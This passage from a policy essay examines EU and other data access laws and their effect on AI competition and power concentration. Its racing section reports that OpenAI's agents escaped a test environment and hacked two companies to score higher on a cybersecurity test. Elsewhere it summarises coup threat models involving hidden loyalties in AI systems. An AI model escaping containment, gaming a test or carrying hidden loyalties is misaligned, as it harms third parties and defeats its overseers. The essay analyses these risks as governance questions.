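Consumer accounts also protect data less than business contracts do. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause that lets Anthropic train on consumers' conversations unless they opt out. Even if they do, the company may use conversations it has flagged for safety review. Anthropic has promised not to train on chats in its personal finance section, but that promise doesn't cover bank records pasted into an ordinary chat. Large developers are therefore more likely to get training data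 from individuals who exercise their own access rights than from the small firms that rent their models.

### The cost of being a recipient

Audits, security and engineering cost roughly the same however many people use the product. Suppose these cost a recipient of Google's European search data €1 million a year. In the earlier invented example, each recipient also pays €1 million a year as an equal share of Google's own costs when ten companies take part. Google may also charge the largest recipients a margin, which could raise their payment to about €1.7 million.

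| Recipient | Users | Audits and engineering, per user | With Google's charge, per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest eligible search engine | 50,000 | €20 | €40 |
| Established small search engine | 1 million | €1 | €2 |
| Large European rival | 10 million | €0.10 | €0.20 |
| Large chatbot | 100 million | €0.01 | €0.03 |

The small engine may gain more from each record, as the studies of Cliqz and Bing suggest. If better results brought it €2 more revenue per user per year, the smallest engine would earn an extra €100,000 but pay €2 million. It would need a million users to break even. If better results brought the chatbot only €0.20 per user per year, it would earn an extra €20 million and pay €2.7 million. The legal minimum of 50,000 users is therefore a poor indicator of which companies can afford to apply.

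Australia's Consumer Data Right gives customers the right to share their bank data, much as open banking does. Only six companies were accredited to receive the data several months after sharing began in July 2020, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills. The pandemic may also have delayed applications, so the figure is weak evidence about the effect of cost.

Other regimes spread the fixed costs differently. Britain's nine largest banks paid for the common standards, so budgeting apps didn't have to. In the United States, an aggregator spreads the cost of reaching thousands of banks over many apps, which depend on it. Under the Data Act, the main cost is finding customers one at a time, which favours companies that already have them. Fixed costs therefore favour large firms most in the bulk regimes with strict audits, where the data is also most sensitive. Lighter audits would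 help small search engines but expose people who search to more risk.

### Ways to steer the benefit

Lawmakers can exclude the largest companies from receiving data, as the Data Act does by barring gatekeepers. But a company becomes a gatekeeper because of the size of its platforms, not its AI. The hotel website Booking has joined the six companies designated in 2023, so it can't receive compressor readings under the Act, while OpenAI and Anthropic can.

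OpenAI may soon be designated a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act. In July 2026 a Commission spokesperson confirmed that ChatGPT's reported user numbers exceeded the Act's thresholds and that designation was possible, according to PinMeTo's *EU weighs ChatGPT as a Digital Markets Act gatekeeper*. If OpenAI is designated, the Data Act's ban will apply to it with no change to the law. The ban still wouldn't apply to a developer with equally strong models but fewer European users, which may include Anthropic. It also wouldn't stop an excluded company from renting its models to the firms that receive the data.

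Purpose limits bind whoever holds the data, so they suit a company that competes usefully in search but already has a very strong general model. They are hard to enforce once a recipient has learned from the data, and they don't affect grounding. The Digital Markets Act also limits how gatekeepers use data they already hold, by barring them from combining personal data from different services without consent. The Commission says its talks with gatekeepers about this rule now focus on training and grounding AI.

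Size-based prices could help small firms more if they applied to fixed costs. In the earlier example, the EU's rules divide Google's €10 million of yearly costs equally among ten recipients. Suppose one is a chatbot with 100 million users and the other nine are search engines with a million each. If the recipients paid by number of users instead, each search engine would owe about €92,000 a year and the chatbot €9.2 million. The chatbot could afford it, since the data would bring it an extra €20 million in revenue. Each search engine would still have to spend €1 million on audits and engineering.

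Shared computing could reduce that remaining cost. In the health data space, the authority runs the secure environment, so a start-up doesn't have to build and audit its own. If ten small search engines split the €1 million annual cost of one audited facility for Google's data, each would pay €100,000, or €2 per user for the smallest. The Commission would have to accept a joint facility, and the engines would have to trust it to keep their work separate. The facility would also need enough computing power, which the health pilot's environments sometimes lacked.

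Reciprocity requires a company that receives data to share data too. Under Australia's Consumer Data Right, an accredited recipient may have to disclose equivalent data that it holds about a customer, if the customer agrees. According to Cuscal's *What are reciprocal data holders?*, the rule is meant to make more data available and to put recipients and data holders on equal terms. The Australian Government's *Supplementary analysis* (2023) explains that an official inquiry recommended requiring recipients to share data from any sector the scheme covers, as well as their own equivalent data.

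None of the seven regimes requires companies to share their customers' data merely because they have received some. The health data space comes closest, because it admits applicants from outside the EU only if their country gives Europeans comparable access. A reciprocity requirement would matter most for the large assistants, since customers otherwise have no easy way to move their data out. If ChatGPT received a customer's bank records under such a requirement, the customer could tell OpenAI to send its version of those records, perhaps with spending already sorted into categories, to a small budgeting app.

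It would also burden small recipients, which would need to build their own secure interfaces, so lawmakers would probably have to exempt them. "Equivalent" data is also hard to define for a chatbot. A lender may learn more from a conversation in which someone explains why they are in debt than from that person's transactions, but no bank holds anything like that conversation.

### Sharing users' conversations

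Developers can learn from chatbot conversations what people want from AI and where it fails them, so conversations could be as useful to a rival chatbot as clicks are to a rival search engine. No law in the seven regimes gives competitors general access to these conversations. Google comes closest to having such a duty. The EU order covers the first query of each AI Mode session, and later talks will settle the terms for Gemini searches. In the American case, the judge refused to make Google share the data used to train its generative models.

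In Europe, OpenAI already has some duties because ChatGPT counts as a search engine, but they don't help its rivals. On 31 August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of designated "very large" search engines under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which deals with the risks of large online services. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the resulting duties, including independent audits and giving data access to regulators and approved researchers who study the risks. The designation covers only the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information (Stan, 2026, *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*), so it doesn't cover conversations in which the chatbot never searches.

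If the Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Markets Act, OpenAI's data-sharing duties would depend on how the Commission classified the service. The law and economics centre ICLE points out that the Act applies only to listed types of service, so a chatbot has to fit one of them. In its April review, the Commission said it would assess whether some AI services are virtual assistants. If ChatGPT were one, OpenAI would have to let users send their data to another company continuously and in real time. If the Commission classified it as a search engine instead, OpenAI would also have to give rivals the same kinds of ranking, query, click and view data that Google must share.

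Bendinelli favours continuous transfer, because people could then try a rival assistant without losing the information their current one has about them. The existing GDPR right is weaker, since most companies have met it by offering a file that users download by hand. But transfers at users' request would supply conversations slowly, and a small company would have to persuade each person to switch or use both services.

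Bulk sharing would supply far more conversations, but protecting people's privacy would be much harder. A search is a few words long, while a conversation about a divorce may run to several pages and identify the people involved without naming them. The EU order already makes Google delete unusually long queries. A similar filter would remove many of the conversations most useful to a rival.

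## What data access does to dangerous concentrations of power

Google dominates search, but it still answers to the courts and regulators that order it to share data. AI safety researchers worry about a more extreme concentration of power, in which a few companies, or a government using their systems, have AI so far ahead of everyone else's that nobody can check them. A data access law could make that less likely by helping others catch up. It could also do harm by putting powerful AI into more hands than anyone can supervise.

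### From a lead in AI to unchecked power

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, starts from the fact that anyone who seizes power today needs help from many people, including soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group would no longer need their consent. Leaders could deploy AI workforces that obey them personally. Someone inside a developer could build a hidden loyalty into systems that an army later adopts. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to the best AI for hacking, weapons design or planning.

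Data access laws could affect only the danger that comes from a few people having exclusive access to advanced AI. A president whose drones obey only the president could be dangerous without having better AI than anyone else. More competition wouldn't necessarily remove AI systems with hidden loyalties either, because those systems can still sell well.

Korinek and Vipra (2024) raise a similar concern from economics in *Concentrating Intelligence*. If future models could do any cognitive work, the market for them would be the whole economy, and concentration in that market would give the companies controlling it unprecedented power. This could happen even if AI never malfunctions. The LessWrong essay *Extreme power concentration* points out that AI makes its operators more powerful when it reliably does what they want.

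A lead in AI capability is not in itself a catastrophe. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, defines power centralisation more loosely and includes unfair distribution of AI's benefits. The first paper's narrower standard is a better test for a data access law, because such a law can make the market for farm advice more competitive without strengthening any check on a company or government that ignores the courts.

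### Access laws as a safeguard

The argument that access laws protect against dangerous concentrations of power depends on four claims: a few developers hold most AI capability, data helps them stay ahead, access laws narrow their lead, and seizing power is harder when others have comparable AI.

The United States and China hold most of the capability. They control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and all fifty top-ranked models come from them, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Among companies, the lead is less secure. Korinek and Vipra counted 16 developers that had overtaken the original GPT-4 by November 2024, about a year after it had led the market alone. Elon Musk's xAI had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding. Newcomers can enter the market so fast that a runaway lead looks unlikely.

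That could change if AI takes over more of the research. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a developer with better internal models uses them to build the next ones faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lab A is three months' work ahead of lab B. B starts out doing one month's work per month, and each additional month's worth of capability raises a lab's pace by 0.1, so A starts at 1.3. After a year, A's lead has grown to ten months' worth of work, but B still reaches each level only about 2.6 months after A did. The danger depends on what a group could do with a 2.6-month head start once AI is powerful enough to matter. The loop also weakens if further progress gets harder quickly.

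Data probably contributes little to such a lead. Korinek and Vipra conclude that user data is not the main source of quality gains in these models. They cite work by Joshua Gans showing that learning from data can favour firms that are behind if the returns to extra data fall quickly enough. Defenders of access laws can answer that users' conversations matter more now than they did in 2024. That is a reasonable argument for sharing conversations, which none of the seven regimes requires in general, but it doesn't support sharing tractor readings.

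Even valuable data would only partly reduce the lead. If a single release gave lab B a month's worth of progress and lab A nothing, B's delay would fall from 2.6 months to 1.7, and the gap in capability would still more than triple within a year. B would catch up that much only if A were ineligible for the data or found it useless. Repeated releases, such as Google's daily search records, would help more than a single one. To counter the intelligence feedback loop, Korinek and Vipra suggest making developers share research results and giving outsiders quick access to the leading companies' best tools, rather than passing data access laws.

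The last claim, that a seizure of power is harder when rivals have comparable AI capability, has more support. *AI-enabled power grabs*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recommends spreading capability because this creates checks and balances, but warns that wide distribution has its own risks. With several strong developers, opponents of a coup could use AI as good as the plotters'.

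A government that wants to misuse AI needs only one willing supplier. When Anthropic refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute a warning shot.

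Competition weakened Anthropic's refusal because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. It also gave other people a chance to object, and nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to resist the pressure. A single supplier could stop the government by refusing, but if it agreed, nobody else would have comparable AI.

The rivals must also be independent of one another. Ten farm apps that rent models from the same two developers do not increase the number of independent AI systems. Governments can also cut off access to rented models. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a US export control directive on Anthropic's models that took effect within days, faster than customers could arrange a replacement.

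Access laws come closest to creating an independent check on power when they apply to search data. A search engine with its own index, such as Brave's, lets people find news that a dominant engine or chatbot ranks low or leaves out. If Google's data keeps a few such engines in business, a company or government will find it harder to control what people can look up, even if none of those engines has a frontier model.

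### The case against wider access

Critics of wider access can argue that every additional capable developer raises the risk of misuse, adds pressure to race and makes a joint slowdown harder to arrange.

The misuse argument is that each developer has its own security, staff and rules on what its models refuse, so an attacker is more likely to find a weak one when there are more developers. Korinek and Vipra warn that publishing models for anyone to download, which is good for competition, would no longer be feasible if the models posed severe safety risks. *Sovereign by necessity?* counters that attackers keep near-frontier capability whatever governments restrict, so a country without access loses its defences and still faces the attacks. This counterargument is stronger for hacking, where defenders can use the same AI to find and fix flaws first, than for biological weapons, where a vaccine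 takes much longer to make than a weapon.

Little of this applies to the data in the seven regimes. Bank transactions and compressor readings can expose the people they describe, but a model doesn't learn to design a weapon from them. The European Health Data Space needs more care because it covers data on pathogens that affect human health. The permit system limits that risk as long as officials understand what a project could produce.

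Racing is a problem because safety work takes time and money that a competitor might spend to get ahead. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) explains that all labs might be safer if they all slowed down, but a lab that slows down alone loses ground. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had paused its model training in response.

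A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies and countries face intense competitive pressure not to slow down on their own, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to coordinate the pace. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, as thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. In September the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI went further, writing in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

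Coordination gets harder as the number of developers grows. If each developer had an independent 90 per cent chance of accepting a slowdown, three developers would all accept 73 per cent of the time, and eight only 43 per cent. Real developers watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, but a single refusal can still undo an agreement. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* lists the possibility that concentration reduces other AI risks as one of the main arguments against working to prevent concentration.

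An agreement to slow down only has to include the companies that can get near the frontier. Most recipients of shared data, such as a start-up that predicts bearing failures, would not have to sign, so they would not complicate the talks. Google's search data is a partial exception, because it could help OpenAI and other large developers compete better with Google in answering questions from the web. But these companies are already racing, and better web answers would add little to the pressure to keep going.

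Competition law could be a greater obstacle to coordination than data access. If developers agreed among themselves to delay products, regulators might treat the agreement as a cartel, which gives governments another reason to take part. The same authorities would then be ordering some companies to compete harder in search while allowing them to hold back together on frontier models. The two policies can coexist as long as the permission to hold back covers only the training of the strongest models.

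### Distillation

Developers can also gain capability from a rival's model without any access law. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Its model thereby gains some of the capability that the stronger model got from its data, computing power and training methods. Ten million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $200,000 at the July 2026 price of Anthropic's Fable 5, $10 per million tokens. That is far less than it costs to train a frontier model.

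American developers have accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling their models. Distillation is common, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the Chinese models' progress it explains, because developers don't disclose what they train on.

The dispute overlaps with an argument about open-weight models. Willison (2026) describes a letter supporting them, which presents learning from existing technologies as a long tradition that has driven innovation. Anthropic did not sign it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation and warned that authoritarian governments could build models more powerful than America's, but he also said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

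If distillation works as well as its critics fear, it spreads general capability far more effectively than any of the seven regimes. It also brings the dangers of wider access, because the company that trains the copy decides what the copy will refuse to do. The comparison below is a rough judgement, since nobody has measured these effects on a common scale.

| What a rival obtains | Effect on the leading developers' general lead | Main risk |
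|---|---|---|
| Machine readings or bank records | Almost none | Harm to the people or firms they describe |
| Google's search logs | Small, through better grounding | Someone identifies a searcher |
| Chatbot conversations | Uncertain, possibly useful for training | Someone identifies a user |
| A strong model's answers in bulk | Potentially large | A capable model with weaker safeguards |
| The strong model's parameters | Removes the lead over that model | Anyone can strip out the safeguards |

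A law designed to spread general capability would have to cover the last two rows, and none of the seven regimes does. The case against wider access therefore mostly doesn't apply to access laws, but they are also a weak safeguard against a dangerous lead.

### One assistant with many records

A company can also gain power over people from their data, even if its AI is no better than anyone else's. Access laws make it easier for one AI assistant to gather records that separate companies used to hold. A Danish farmer could connect a bank account under the open banking rules, a tractor under the Data Act and a Google search history under the Digital Markets Act. From 2029 the farmer could add a patient summary.

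These records reveal much more together than they do separately. The bank account shows that the farm will run short of cash in March, the tractor's hours show that the farmer has stopped working two of the fields, and the search history includes land prices and the symptoms of heart disease. A lender, a seed supplier or a neighbour who wants to buy land would pay well for this combination, and an ordinary language model could assemble it. If 100,000 farms used the same assistant, its provider might also learn that a region's harvest was failing before grain prices reflected it.

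The assistant's provider can use this power without selling any data. For example, it could recommend a partner bank's loan when the farmer is most likely to accept. Purpose limits such as PSD2's give some protection, but each law limits only the use of data obtained under it, and none covers the combined profile. The Digital Markets Act's rule on combining data binds only gatekeepers.

The farmer chose the assistant, can withdraw access and benefits from advice that takes the whole farm into account. Whether the provider's power becomes dangerous depends on how easily the farmer can leave. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) treats concentrated power as most problematic when people can't understand a decision, negotiate terms, change provider or obtain a review. Most chatbots' memory is still hard to move to another provider, so a farmer who left after five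 years would have to start again with an assistant that has no record of the farm.

An assistant that keeps copies of all a user's records also gives a government a single place to request them. Investigators who want someone's spending, movements and searches now have to approach a bank, a manufacturer and Google, and each of them can object. With the assistant, one demand to its provider may be enough. Providers can reduce this risk by fetching records only when the user asks a question and deleting them afterwards.

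### What governments can demand under the Data Act

The Data Act gives public bodies a right to data that companies hold if they show an "exceptional need" and explain their request. In a public emergency, such as a flood, an epidemic or a major cyberattack, the company must normally supply the data free of charge. The request can include personal data if other data is not enough. The company has five working days to object.

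Outside emergencies, the right is much narrower. The body may ask only for non-personal data, for a specific public task set out in law, and only after it has tried other ways to get the data, such as buying it. The company can charge its costs plus a reasonable margin, and small firms are exempt. An environmental agency legally required to monitor rivers could, for example, ask machinery manufacturers how much fertiliser farmers had spread in each district.

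The Digital Omnibus would remove this second right by limiting data demands to public emergencies. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) lists this limit among its measures to simplify EU data law. The agency could then demand the fertiliser data after a chemical spill, but not to find out why a river was slowly deteriorating. The Omnibus is not yet law, so the existing right still applies.

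Narrowing the right would do little to protect people from an overbearing state, because the Data Act's provisions already exclude bodies that investigate crimes or collect taxes and customs duties. Those bodies use powers from other laws, which the Omnibus would leave in place. The proposal would mainly affect statisticians, environmental agencies and similar bodies. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* (2026) warns that they would come to depend on voluntary sharing or purchases, often on terms set by dominant data holders. Companies can object that responding to requests costs money and that the rules are vague, but better guidance would address both complaints without abolishing the right.

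EDRi's warning matters more as companies come to know more than the state about harvests, traffic or prices. A government that can't obtain such data has to rely on what the companies say they are doing.

### Access rights for overseers

Access laws can also serve people who want to scrutinize a company rather than compete with it. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Regulators can demand data to check whether a company complies with the act and require it to explain how its algorithms work. Outside researchers can request internal data to study "systemic risks", which include harm to elections, public health and fundamental rights.

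A researcher applies to the national regulator, usually in the country where the company has its European base. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, keep the data secure and publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the company a formal request. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. If it asks for changes, it must suggest an alternative.

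The detailed rules have applied only since October 2025, so few studies can have used them. But the European Commission has already enforced the duty. In December 2025 it fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

ChatGPT's search function will come under Article 40 around the turn of the year, four months after the Commission designated it. A researcher could then study which websites ChatGPT cites when people search for advice on vaccines, and how the answers differ between countries. Article 40 would not let them study the models OpenAI sells to businesses or the agents that escaped from its test environment in July.

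Other laws require developers to disclose some of the same information, but to governments. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand documents and test the models itself. A panel of independent scientists can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but cannot demand anything from the developer directly.

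California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which matters because a developer could gain a dangerous lead before releasing a model. The public will see only anonymised annual summaries of the incidents.

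No law appears to give independent researchers a general right to AI developers' usage and incident data. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists incident reporting and sharing, along with the exchange of information across borders, among the most evident gaps in countries' responses to frontier AI risks. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes independent oversight bodies that could subpoena evidence from companies.

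A right modelled on Article 40 could cover the number and type of requests a developer blocked, the incidents it recorded, and how much of its own research its models carried out. The last figure would show whether an intelligence feedback loop had begun. Pacing frontier AI development depends on measurements like these, because no company will slow down for long if it can't tell whether its rivals have too. 80,000 Hours recommends developing technical inspections to find hidden loyalties in models, and inspectors would probably need access to the model and its training records as well as usage data.

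Developers can object that such records would help attackers and competitors. A list of the requests that got past a model's safeguards would show people how to misuse it. A secure environment like the one planned for health records would partly address this objection. Users' conversations would still need strong protection, but many questions can be answered with totals alone.

If incident reports and usage data went to only one government, that government would learn what the strongest systems can do before anyone else. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government may pressure a developer that limits use of its systems. Article 40 spreads knowledge of these systems more widely, because any qualified university team can apply for access and must publish what it finds.
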